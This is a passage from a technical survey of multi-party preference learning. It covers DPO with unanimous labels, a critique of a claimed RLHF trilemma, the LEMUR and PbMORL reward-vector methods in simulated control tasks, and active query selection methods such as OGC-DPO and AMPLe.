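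The method is least efficient when two parties want opposite things, which is also when they most need a compromise. They agree only if one of them answers against its own preference, so the method can learn how to resolve their conflict only from such mistakes. If neither party made any, it would have nothing to learn from.

In their HH-RLHF experiment, Shirali and colleagues obtained unanimous labels by drawing new simulated answers from the three types until all three agreed. Every pair therefore got a usable label, but the improvement of about four percentage points over pooling does not account for the number of answers this took. For a pair like medium and short, reaching agreement would take about 11 rounds, or 32 answers.

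Shirali and colleagues prove that this kind of training has to discard the other pairs, even though doing so seems wasteful. If there are more than three parties and they follow the Bradley–Terry model, any loss that learns the right policy must ignore every pair on which the parties disagree. The theorem applies to losses that depend on the two responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them.

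In an example with four parties, the first prefers option 2 by 6 and the others each prefer option 1 by 2, so the average gap is zero. In 68% of cases, the first party chooses option 2 and the others choose option 1. A loss that used these answers would favour option 1 because more parties prefer it. If all four parties were indifferent, the average gap would also be zero, but three-to-one splits would favour each option equally often. The policy stores only the average gap for the pair, so it cannot distinguish the two situations or correct for the difference. In both situations, unanimous answers favour each option equally often, as they should when the average gap is zero.

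### Keeping a reward for each party

The theorem does not apply to separate reward models, because they store a gap for each party. In the example with four parties, the first party's model learns 6, the other three models each learn −2, and the average is zero. Every label is useful, including those where the parties disagree, and the parties do not have to label the same pairs.

Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the separate rewards, relabelling the dataset with the average and then training with ordinary DPO. If each type's reward gap between the medium and short summaries is learned separately, it takes about 390 labels to show at two standard errors that the short summary has the higher average reward. The method based on unanimous answers needs about 650, with its error calculated the same way. The difference is modest with three parties, but with separate models the number of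 labels per party does not grow sharply as parties are added.

With a separate reward model for each party, the designer can also try the average, the product or the minimum as the welfare function without asking anyone another question, although the last two still need a zero point from another source. Unanimous answers reveal only the sum of the parties' gaps, so they can be used only for the average.

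Learning a separate reward for each party means training and storing a model for each one, which quickly takes a lot of computation and memory if each is a full language model. It takes much less in the setting of Zhong and colleagues, where all parties use the same features and each adds only $r$ numbers of its own. Their policy optimization still requires a lot of computation, however, because it has to search for the worst plausible rewards for every policy it considers. Every party also has to give enough labels for its own reward, and the designer has to know which party each annotator belongs to. If the designer doesn't know, annotators can be sorted into groups by their answers, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, but the bounds do not account for annotators placed in the wrong group.

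### Is there a trilemma?

These results suggest that representing many parties is expensive but feasible if their rewards are related. A more pessimistic claim comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time. They define the three properties as follows:

- Representativeness means that the estimated value of the policy is within $\epsilon$ of its average value to the population.
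- Tractability means that the numbers of samples and computing steps grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- Robustness means that when something goes wrong, such as a change in users or an attack on the data, the policy's average value stays above a minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$.

They claim that achieving the first and third together takes at least about

$$\frac{\kappa\, 2^{d_{\text{context}}}}{\epsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

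operations, where $d_{\text{context}}$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With 50 dimensions, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, a $\delta$ of 0.001 and a population of a million, this is about $10^{16}$ if $\kappa$ is 1.

Sahoo and colleagues call this a proven result, but they state the trilemma only informally, give no proof of the formula and do not define $\kappa$. The formula also conflicts with their argument that larger populations make the problem harder. They use $n$ elsewhere for the size of the population, and the formula has $n$ in the denominator, so raising the population from a million to a billion lowers the claimed minimum to about $10^{13}$.

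The definitions do not support the claim either. Representativeness, as defined, requires only an accurate estimate of one average. If each person's value for the final policy lies between 0 and 1 and people can report it, then about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The estimate can be accurate even if the policy gives a minority nothing. Almost any policy also counts as robust if the designer sets the minimum low enough.

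The exponential number of samples comes from worst-case assumptions elsewhere in the paper. In one passage, the number of samples is the number of people times the number of possible disturbances, divided by $\epsilon^2$. This assumes that one person's answer in one situation reveals nothing about other people or other situations. If preferences were that arbitrary, 50 yes-or-no facts about a situation would create $2^{50}$ unrelated cases, and learning would be hopeless even with one person, so the exponential number does not come from conflict between people.

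Shared structure avoids the need for so many comparisons. If each party's reward is a weighted sum of the same 50 facts, and the matrix of all parties' weights has rank 3, then 1,000 parties have about 3,100 unknown numbers in total, and an answer in one situation helps predict answers in all the others. Sahoo and colleagues recommend research on structured representations and concede that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the requirements in specific settings. Fewer comparisons are enough only if the parties' preferences actually have this structure. If a party's preferences depend on a combination of facts that the features leave out, more labels will not reveal it.

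Shared structure helps much less with robustness. The bounds of Zhong and colleagues assume honest answers, so they offer no protection against the strategic annotators that Kleine Buening and colleagues studied. They also assume that the policy will meet the same mix of prompts as in the labelled comparisons. If users start asking about something that did not vary in any of those comparisons, the coverage coefficient becomes infinite and the bounds no longer guarantee anything. The bounds cover the number of labels but not computing time, because they assume that the learner finds the best joint fit of $U$ and the $z_i$, and an optimizer can get stuck on that problem.

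## Learning a reward vector from comparisons in simulated control tasks

The bounds for several parties assume that every reward is a weighted sum of known features. With a simulated robot, the learner instead receives joint angles and speeds, and has to discover what the annotators respond to. Neural networks can often do this, but nobody has proved how many labels they need, so the evidence comes from experiments. PbMORL, from Mu and colleagues, learns one reward vector from labels given under many weights. LEMUR, from Adikari and colleagues, learns a separate reward for each annotator.

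### PbMORL: one reward vector for every weighting

In PbMORL, the annotator answers each question under a stated weight vector $\mathbf w$. A neural network turns each state and action into a vector of scores, one per objective. If $\hat{\mathbf R}(A)$ is the sum of these vectors over segment $A$, the predicted chance that the annotator chooses $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid \mathbf w) = \sigma\big(\mathbf w^\top(\hat{\mathbf R}(A)-\hat{\mathbf R}(B))\big)$$

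Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss.

If every label used weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the labels would determine only the sum of the two rewards. Varying the weights separates them. Suppose an annotator who compares the delivery robot's policies F and M picks M whenever the weight on speed is below 0.625 and F whenever it is above. The two policies must then score equally at 0.625, so F's advantage in speed is three fifths of M's advantage in energy saving. This matches the true scores, where F is 3 better on speed and M is 5 better on energy. The labels therefore fix the relative scale of the two rewards, which could not be learned from labels that compare policies on speed and energy separately.

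PbMORL repeats the following steps:

1. The policy acts under varying weights and stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. At regular intervals, the learner draws 300 pairs of segments and 10 weight vectors. The annotator compares every pair under every weight vector, which gives 3,000 labels.
3. The reward network trains on the labels and then recalculates the rewards of everything in the buffer.
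4. The policy trains on the buffer with Envelope Q-learning, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues. It takes the weights as an input, so one network can serve any weighting.

At nine seconds per answer, a person would need seven and a half hours for a single round of 3,000 labels. Mu and colleagues used a scripted annotator, so their labels took no human time.

They also prove that comparisons under all possible weights are enough to find every policy on a convex Pareto front. Comparisons on one objective at a time can also find policies in a concave part of the front, because they show directly whether one policy dominates another. The proofs go through every policy in turn and assume an annotator who correctly compares any two segments under any weights. They show that the labels contain the necessary information, but not how many labels a learner needs.

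The researchers compared PbMORL only with Envelope Q-learning trained on the true rewards. They measured expected utility, the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. PbMORL roughly matched Envelope Q-learning on a submarine searching a grid for treasure and on a decision tree whose leaves hold six nutrients. It also came close in a game of collecting gold and gems, but it found a poorer set of trade-offs there.

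On two more realistic tasks, an energy store and a car on a three-lane highway, PbMORL had higher expected utility than the version trained on the true rewards. The preference labels cannot have added information, because the scripted annotator computed them from those same true rewards. Mu and colleagues credit the flexibility of preferences, but the learned reward may just be easier to train on. A collision on the highway gives a penalty in a single step, while a reward network fitted to whole segments can spread that penalty over the steps that led to the collision. The true-reward version's performance on the highway also fell sharply partway through training and recovered slowly, which suggests a problem with its training rather than its reward.

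### Hypervolume

When a method returns several policies, researchers often score the whole set by its hypervolume. They choose a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective, then measure the region of outcomes that at least one policy equals or beats. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. For the delivery robot, with a reference point of (0, 0), the policies F, M and S cover an area of 61. F and S alone would cover 36. Adding D would not change the area, because M dominates it.

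The number depends heavily on the reference point. If it moves to (−10, −10), the three policies cover an area of 361 and losing M still reduces the area by 25, so M's share drops from 41% to 7%. Percentage differences in hypervolume therefore mean little by themselves, and values from different tasks are not comparable. A large hypervolume also does not guarantee a good compromise, because a few excellent extreme policies can cover most of the region.

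### LEMUR: one reward model for each annotator

PbMORL assumes a single annotator who can take up any weighting. In LEMUR, each annotator has their own fixed weights over hidden objectives, and the method works as follows:

1. Before anybody answers a question, an exploring policy collects 50,000 to 100,000 steps of experience. It earns more reward the further a new state lies from similar states that it has already visited.
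2. Each annotator compares pairs of 50-step segments drawn at random from this experience.
3. A separate reward network for each annotator trains on that annotator's labels alone.
4. The learner recalculates the rewards in the replay buffer, so every stored step has one up-to-date score per annotator.
5. Six policies act and train, each with its own weights over the annotators. After a fixed number of steps, the method returns to step 2.

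All six policies use the same buffer. Each stored step has a score for each annotator, so policies that favor different annotators can learn from the same step by applying their own weights. When Adikari and colleagues switched off parts of the method in one task, removing the shared buffer hurt performance most. Leaving old rewards in the buffer hurt it modestly. Without the exploration stage, the policies improved faster at first but ended up worse.

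The reward networks use the same kind of label as PbMORL, with the weights stated. For each question, the learner draws weights at random near the annotator's own, and a scripted annotator answers according to the drawn weights. With two objectives and an annotator who gives speed a weight of 0.6, about two thirds of the draws fall between 0.51 and 0.69. A person with that weight prefers the delivery robot's middle course M to F, but the script would choose F whenever the drawn speed weight exceeds 0.625, which happens about 40% of the time.

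A person could hardly raise the importance they give to speed from 0.60 to 0.65 on request. The method also needs each annotator's weights to turn the network's vector into one score, which is an odd requirement when nobody has specified the objectives. Somebody might be able to give a weight for comfort without being able to measure it, but a designer who knows that an annotator gives speed a weight of 0.6 could usually record the speed directly.

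Adikari and colleagues argue that stated weights reduce the number of labels needed but are not essential. In one test they replaced each annotator's network with three ordinary reward models, which each output a single number and do not take weights as input. The policies still improved steadily for both annotators, though returns were somewhat lower and varied more between runs. This version is closer to what a designer could do with real people, but the main comparisons do not use it.

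### Four tasks and how much their annotators disagree

The main experiments use two scripted annotators and four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, hopping on one leg, running on two legs, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Each result comes from five runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Hidden objectives | First annotator's weights | Second annotator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | approach, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, final landing | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.05 |
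| Hopper | speed, jump height, energy | 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 |
| Cheetah | speed, effort | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| MetaWorld | progress with the drawer, effort | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

The LEMUR paper describes these annotators as having conflicting goals, where one prefers precise landings or fast running and the other prefers to save fuel or energy. Their weights suggest much milder conflicts. In LunarLander, both annotators care most about the approach and differ only over which engine's fuel matters.

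In Cheetah, the size of the conflict depends on the units of speed and effort, and some of the reported returns let us work them out. One policy earned 2,332 from the first annotator and 1,485 from the second. Its speed score $v$ and effort score $e$ must satisfy

$$0.6v + 0.4e = 2332, \qquad 0.4v + 0.6e = 1485$$

which gives about 4,000 for speed and −200 for effort. The policy earns 20 points of speed for each point of effort. The second annotator, who supposedly prefers a slow and efficient gait, accepts more effort whenever a point of it buys at least 1.5 points of speed. Both annotators would therefore much rather see this robot run than stand still, although they might disagree about the last small increase in speed.

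### The rival methods

Adikari and colleagues compare LEMUR with PbMORL and four other methods, two of which are simple baselines. One baseline learns a separate reward for each annotator, as LEMUR does, but trains a single policy on the average of these rewards. The other pools both annotators' labels in one reward model. For reference, they also train LEMUR's six policies on the annotators' true rewards and call this version the oracle.

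A third method, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from those of an imitating policy, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. It then uses comparisons only to find the weights on these rewards. The method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it after each comparison, and trains the policy on the average weights.

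Learning the reward vector takes very few comparisons. In a small grid world, an agent had to escort six lost people to safety and operate a fire extinguisher.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved, out of 6 | Steps spent on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.8 | 40 |
| One reward model (Christiano and colleagues' method) | 1,000 | 5.6 | 12 |

But Peschl and colleagues had also given MORAL the reward for fighting the fire and 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. MORAL only had to learn how much each goal mattered, which needs far fewer answers than learning the goals themselves. A single scripted judge decided the trade-off, so the experiment does not show how two people who disagree would agree on one.

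The comparisons only reweight rewards that MORAL has already learned, so they cannot add a new one. In another test, both experts avoided breaking vases while the judge always preferred the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer vases as training went on. This limit protects against a malicious judge when the experts behave well, but it would also prevent an honest judge from correcting a mistake that the experts share.

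*Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) introduces the last rival, FPbRL, which learns a reward vector from comparisons and trains one policy to maximize a generalized Gini score. This score gives the most weight to whoever is worst off. A later journal article, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), reports that FPbRL balances efficiency and fairness even when the preferences are imperfect. But like the max-min rule, FPbRL needs a zero point for each party's reward, which comparisons do not supply.

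### What the comparison with PbMORL shows

PbMORL is the closest match to LEMUR because it also returned a set of policies. The population had six policies wherever the two methods used the same optimizer. The table gives their average hypervolumes, with the standard deviation across runs, and the rank correlation between learned and true rewards. A correlation of 1 means the reward model puts all steps in the right order. The LEMUR paper gives no correlation for LunarLander.

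| Task | LEMUR hypervolume | PbMORL hypervolume | LEMUR correlation | PbMORL correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 | – | – |
| Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MetaWorld | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

LEMUR is clearly ahead on Hopper. On the other three tasks, LEMUR and PbMORL are within one standard deviation of each other, and PbMORL has the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's policies are also more evenly spaced along the front on average, most clearly on Hopper.

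Adikari and colleagues attribute PbMORL's weaker results to pooling the labels, which they say forces it to average over contradictions. An ordinary reward model does have this problem, but here each label includes the weights it was given under. If one annotator prefers F to M at a speed weight of 0.8 and the other prefers M to F at a speed weight of 0.2, the same reward vector fits both answers. Pooling should even help, because one network then learns the shared objectives from twice as many labels.

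PbMORL's learned rewards were as accurate as LEMUR's on Cheetah. It is unclear why they were much less accurate on Hopper. Conflict between annotators is not enough to explain the difference unless the weights were somehow missing from the pooled labels. It would be a stronger explanation if the annotators also differed in what they meant by an objective, because no single reward vector would then fit them all.

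The hypervolumes on Cheetah also don't show how much better LEMUR's best compromise was than PbMORL's. Adikari and colleagues scored both with a Gini rule that gives two thirds of the weight to the worse-off annotator, and LEMUR's reached 4,886 while PbMORL's reached 3,313. They used the true returns to identify the best compromise in each set, which a designer could not do.

### Why the single-policy methods look so weak

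The policies trained on averaged rewards or on pooled labels hardly improved in any of the four tasks. Adikari and colleagues say this supports the view that combining conflicting rewards into one number degrades performance, but other results in the same paper make that hard to accept.

On Cheetah, averaging the two annotators' rewards gives equal weights on speed and effort. An agent should be able to learn this as easily as either annotator's own reward, and a policy that ran fast would please both. The Gini test gives stronger evidence that combining the rewards into one number did little harm as long as the rest of LEMUR stayed in place. Adikari and colleagues had all six LEMUR policies maximize one Gini score instead of six different weighted sums, and the annotators' returns were about as good as before. The simple baselines had only one policy, so they lacked the shared buffer, which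 had mattered most when the researchers removed LEMUR's parts one at a time. Training six policies with a shared buffer on the average reward would be a useful further test.

The scoring also favours methods that return a set. Each annotator's score is the highest return from any policy over recent episodes, and the two annotators may use different policies. The delivery robot shows how much difference this can make:

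| Policies returned | Score for the first annotator | Score for the second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| M alone | 7 | 7 |
| F and S | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The set with F and S gets the higher scores, although it contains no compromise. The scores are appropriate if each annotator can run a different policy, but not if both must share one robot. They also come from single training episodes that vary by chance, so taking the highest return tends to favor a method with six policies over a method with one, because it has more chances of a lucky result.

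FPbRL was also at a disadvantage on the three tasks with continuous movement because it used PPO, which learns only from recent experience, while LEMUR used soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience. Adikari and colleagues kept PPO because the fairness method depends on that kind of algorithm. When they ran LEMUR and the oracle with PPO on Cheetah, both learned far more slowly. Some of FPbRL's poor performance may therefore be due to PPO rather than to fairness or its use of labels.

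For MORAL they made the opposite choice and replaced its original PPO with soft actor-critic, which improved it considerably. It did well early on LunarLander and Hopper, but on Hopper its returns peaked in the middle of training and then declined. MORAL learns its rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed, so they may become unreliable when the policy reaches situations the experts never showed. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem when they collected labels only at the start.

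### Fewer labels, wrong labels and more annotators

Most of the remaining tests use Cheetah, where the default is 3,900 labels per annotator, in 13 sessions of 300. Adikari and colleagues varied the total from 260 to 5,200. With more labels, the policies learned faster and ended up better, but even 260 were enough for reasonable returns from both annotators. Changing which pairs the annotators saw made only a small difference. Longer segments helped more.

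These are few labels for networks with over 100,000 adjustable parameters. They probably suffice partly because the hidden rewards are simple. On Cheetah, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of forward speed and effort, both of which the network can compute from the robot's movements. A person's idea of considerate driving probably depends on much more, so 260 labels might be far too few to learn it.

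LEMUR also performed reasonably well when the researchers flipped up to 15% of the labels at random, while PbMORL's performance deteriorated. Random flips only roughly imitate human error, because they affect obvious choices as often as close ones. People err mostly on close choices, where their answers are nearly random, whereas simulated labels with 15% flipped are still correct for 85% of even the closest choices.

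With three or four annotators, the policies again stayed close to the oracle. Adikari and colleagues present this as scaling to more objectives, but Cheetah has only two, speed and effort, and each additional annotator weights them differently. The test therefore shows that LEMUR can fit several reward models at once, but not what happens when a new annotator cares about something the others ignore.

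The researchers also increased the conflict on Cheetah by changing the annotators' weights on speed from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. LEMUR stayed above 90% of the oracle's return for each annotator, counting a random policy's return as zero. On Hopper, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the usual weights and 86–97% with more strongly opposed ones. When the annotators nearly agreed, it again came close to the oracle.

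Because LEMUR learns each reward separately, one annotator's labels cannot spoil the other's reward model. The scoring also lets each annotator use a different policy, so a method can do well at any level of conflict by providing a policy specialized for each one. The tests show that strong disagreement does not disrupt learning, but they do not measure how much each annotator would have to give up under a shared policy.

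LEMUR returns all six policies without selecting that one, and Adikari and colleagues leave open which trade-off is fair. The Gini version comes closer to selecting one, because the designer picks a welfare function in advance and every policy optimizes it. The zero points of the learned rewards then need a justification, as they do in FPbRL.

### Two people and 400 answers

In the small human trial of LEMUR by Adikari and colleagues, two of the paper's authors each gave 200 answers about the same pairs of looping Cheetah videos. One had short written instructions to prefer fast forward movement, and the other had instructions to prefer calm movement with little effort. They could also call a pair equal or skip it as incomparable.

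The researchers also trained a separate policy on each person's answers. The first policy moved in long, bounding strides, and the second stayed in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a set of policies from both people's answers, and the researchers describe one as balanced between the two preferences. The trial suggests that a few hundred human answers can teach a simulated robot visibly different ways of moving, and that people can work with a plain instruction instead of numerical weights.

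The trial with two people did not measure how good the compromise was. There were no scripted rewards for scoring the policies, so the researchers judged the balance by looking at the movements. The two annotators disagreed because of the instructions they were given. Independent annotators with their own preferences might answer less consistently, or disagree about more than speed and effort. The researchers did not test any rival methods with human labels, so LEMUR's advantage over them has been shown only with scripted annotators.

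## Choosing which pair and which objective to ask about

LEMUR's annotators compared clips the learner drew at random. A random pair may show two almost identical strides, or repeat a comparison whose answer the reward model already predicts. Active querying avoids some of these questions by using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Bisection is a simple case, because each answer about the delivery robot's speed weight determines the next question. When the rewards themselves are unknown, there is no single range to halve, so the designer needs another way to judge how useful an answer would be.

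### Uncertainty, expected change and coverage

One approach is to ask about the pair for which the reward model's predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is closest to 50%. But a prediction near 50% can mean either that the model has not learned which clip is better or that the clips are equally good, in which case the answer is random and provides almost no information. To distinguish these cases, a designer can train several reward models from different starting points. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, a label would help show which model is more accurate, but if they all predict 50%, the pair is probably a tie.

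Another approach estimates how far a label would move the policy. Under DPO, a label changes the policy in proportion to $q - Y$, where $q$ is the policy's probability that the first response wins and $Y$ is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If $q$ is 0.95, a label favoring the first response produces a step proportional to 0.05, and a label favoring the second produces a step proportional to 0.95 in the opposite direction.

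Coverage favours questions unlike those already asked. Each question becomes a list of numbers $g$, such as the direction in which its label would push the model's parameters. A matrix $V$ keeps the record of past questions, starting from the identity matrix and adding $gg^\top$ for each one. The novelty of a new question is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

After three questions of length 1 in the same direction, a fourth such question has a novelty of $1/\sqrt{1+3} = 0.5$. A question of length 1 at right angles to them has a novelty of 1. Statisticians call a set of questions D-optimal if it maximizes the determinant of $V$. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes several recent adaptations of this idea to preference data.

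Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply coverage to the language model they are training. In each round the model generates new responses, and the learner selects the pairs whose gradients are most novel. For a wide, fully connected network, they prove that the error in a pair's learned reward gap is at most proportional to the pair's novelty, plus a small constant. They argue that the result also holds for the transformers used in practice. Long texts tend to produce small gradients, so they scale every gradient to length 1 to keep the method from favouring short responses.

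APO, an earlier method from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), measures uncertainty in a feature space instead. Lin and colleagues object that such methods ignore the model being trained when choosing data, even though different models may need different labels.

### Why one label can be better than two

ActiveDPO and APO both choose pairs for a single objective. The simplest way to extend them to two objectives is to have the annotator judge each chosen pair on both, but the second label is often a poor use of the budget.

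Sometimes the objectives overlap. In HelpSteer, for example, helpfulness and correctness conflict on only 2.7% of pairs. Once the helpfulness label is known, a correctness label on the same pair adds at most about 0.18 bits of information, while a helpfulness label on a new pair can add up to one bit (the information in a fair coin toss).

How much a label changes the policy also depends on what the policy has already learned. Suppose a chatbot's policy gives response A a 90% chance of beating response B. Annotators choose A 90% of the time when judging helpfulness and 30% of the time when judging harmlessness. On average, a helpfulness label pushes the policy by $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ and a harmlessness label pushes it by $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. Labelling two such pairs for harmlessness therefore gives twice the expected push of labelling one pair on both objectives.

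The helpfulness label can even do harm in a small batch. Nine times out of ten it slightly strengthens the preference for A, and one time in ten it shifts the preference towards B by nine times as much. These changes cancel out over many labels, but over a few they mostly add random variation.

### How OGC-DPO selects a query

In OGC-DPO, the method of Vu and colleagues, a query consists of a pair and an objective. Each round works as follows:

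1. The current policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. With five objectives, there are 15,000 possible queries.
2. For each pair, the learner calculates the policy's preference $q$ and the direction $\phi$ in which a label would push the policy's parameters.
3. A small estimator for each objective $k$ predicts $p_k$, the chance that the annotator will prefer the first response on that objective.
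4. The learner selects the query with the highest score, adds it to that objective's record and repeats until it has 300 queries.
5. The annotator answers, and the labels train both the estimators and the policy.

The score is the expected push multiplied by its novelty:

$$u_k = |q - p_k| \,\sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1} \phi}$$

All objectives share the same $\phi$, because any label on the pair makes one of its two responses more likely. The learner therefore needs to compute only one gradient per pair, which it compresses to 4,096 numbers and scales to length 1. Each objective has its own record $V_k$, so a direction that many helpfulness labels have covered can still be new for harmlessness.

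Suppose the learner must choose among four queries about two pairs, A and B, whose directions are at right angles. It has already asked for 12 helpfulness labels on pairs like A, each with a gap of 0.5 between $q$ and $p_k$. These labels add $12 \times 0.5^2 = 3$ to the starting value of 1 in that direction, so another helpfulness query about A has a novelty of $1/\sqrt 4 = 0.5$. For each of the other three queries, the objective's record does not yet cover the pair's direction.

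| Query | Policy's preference | Predicted label | Gap | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| A, harmlessness | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| B, helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, harmlessness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The learner first selects harmlessness on A. This raises the harmlessness record in A's direction to $1 + 0.35^2 = 1.12$, which lowers the score of any similar harmlessness query by about 6%. It then selects helpfulness on B. A rule based on label uncertainty would have started with harmlessness on B, which has the lowest score here.

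If the policy and an estimator both give 50% because neither has learned anything about a certain kind of pair, the gap is zero and the learner will not select the pair, however new it is. The estimators therefore need reasonable initial training. In the first round, the learner picks all 300 queries at random and divides them equally among the objectives, which gives each estimator 150 labels with two objectives but only 60 with five. When Vu and colleagues skipped this initial training, the average reward of one of their models was lower in every round on all three datasets.

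Picking queries one at a time is also guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain in coverage for each round after the first. This guarantee concerns the directions the estimators predict, so it does not show how good the policy will be.

### What the experiments found

Vu and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters for six rounds of 300 labels each. They used three datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with two objectives (helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback with four, and HelpSteer with five. Publicly available reward models, rather than people, supplied every label, and the same reward models scored the trained policies. The table gives the average score over all objectives, with PKU-SafeRLHF on a different scale from the other two datasets.

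| Model | Objectives | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2 | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 79.69 | 79.63 | 79.80 | 80.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 78.05 | 77.97 | 78.60 | 78.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 75.22 | 75.10 | 75.20 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 69.46 | 69.41 | 69.45 | 69.55 |
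| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 69.38 | 69.38 | 69.44 | 69.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 | 67.86 | 67.90 | 67.92 | 67.97 |

OGC-DPO has the highest average in every row. Its clearest success is with Qwen3.5-9B and two objectives, where it also scored higher on the worse objective (6.74, against 5.43 with random queries). GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, preferred this policy to the starting model in 70.0% of comparisons, against 65.9% for the policy trained with random queries.

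ActiveDPO and APO did worse than random choice with all three models on the two-objective data. With Qwen3.5-9B, they improved harmlessness but made helpfulness worse, and their scores on the worse objective were 1.58 and 1.96. GPT-4o preferred ActiveDPO's policy to the starting model only 41.1% of the time.

Poor selection may be only part of the explanation. ActiveDPO and APO used their 300 labels on 150 pairs, each judged on both objectives, while random choice could cover nearly 300 pairs. Vu and colleagues did not test random pairs labelled on both objectives, a comparison that would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of seeing fewer pairs. Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO performed better than competing methods with a single objective.

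With four and five objectives, OGC-DPO scores only 0.05 to 0.24 points higher than the strongest competing method. The standard deviations are often as large as this lead, and they measure variation across three evaluations rather than across repeated training runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Choosing queries may help less as objectives are added, but the labels may also have been much noisier in these experiments. Vu and colleagues drew each label at random, preferring the first response with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is the first response's raw reward-model score minus the second's. In PKU-SafeRLHF the scores often differ by several points, so the labels are almost certain. For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, their examples show scores multiplied by 100, so a difference of 5 points is a raw difference of 0.05, which gives only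 a 51% chance of choosing the better response.

In one example, a model answers that neither a banana nor a cabbage is clothing, while another answers that a banana is. The first answer scores 89 for honesty and the second −2, yet the formula would favour the right answer only 71% of the time. By the $16/g^2$ rule, detecting a raw gap of 0.05 takes about 6,400 labels, more than three times the entire budget. With such labels, no method of choosing queries can help much. However, GPT-4o preferred the trained policies to the starting models in roughly 60% of comparisons on these datasets, so the labels may have been more informative than the formula suggests.

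### Which clips to show in control tasks

In simulated control, choosing pairs carefully has helped only modestly. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR's random selection with a version that drew ten times as many candidate pairs and kept those the reward model was most uncertain about. On Cheetah, the second version did slightly but consistently better for both annotators.

One likely reason is that LEMUR's exploration stage had already collected varied clips, so random pairs covered most of what the annotators cared about. The hidden rewards were also simple. Each annotator gave only one overall judgement per pair, so there was no choice about which objective to ask about.

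Segment length mattered more. With the number of queries fixed at 300 per annotator, Adikari and colleagues tried segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. Policies trained with the shorter segments learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Policies trained with 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. Longer segments may help because they show more of the movement that the annotator is judging.

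Scripted annotators probably make short segments look better than they are. A program can score a single step exactly, while a person would see only a still image of a robot in mid-stride. On the other hand, 50-step clips take longer to watch, so the same number of queries takes more human time.

### When only the weights are unknown

The choice of question can matter more when the designer already has a reward function for each objective. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) describes a method, AMPLe, that learns how much weight a chatbot user gives to attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The user only has to say which of two responses is better overall.

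AMPLe keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and selects the pair whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely. For the delivery robot, if every speed weight between 0 and 1 is equally probable at first, it selects the pair F and S, because the answer changes at a weight of 0.5. Comparing F with M would split the range at 0.625.

After each answer, AMPLe multiplies the probability of the weights that agree with it by $1-\gamma$ and that of the others by $\gamma$, then rescales the total to 1. Ordinary bisection would permanently discard the weights that disagree. With $\gamma = 0.2$, if the owner picks F, speed weights above 0.5 have 80% of the probability and those below have 20%. If the owner picked F by mistake, giving the opposite answer to the same question restores the original even split.

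Oh and colleagues use this rule instead of the Bradley–Terry formula because, as they prove, the usual update with randomly chosen questions is not guaranteed to converge on the true weights. It can fail when the assumed noise level is wrong. Suppose the robot's owner has a speed weight of 0.6 and never makes mistakes, so they always choose F over S. If the model assumes occasional errors, it treats a long run of identical answers as evidence of a strong preference. When this is the only comparison, its estimate of the speed weight moves towards 1.

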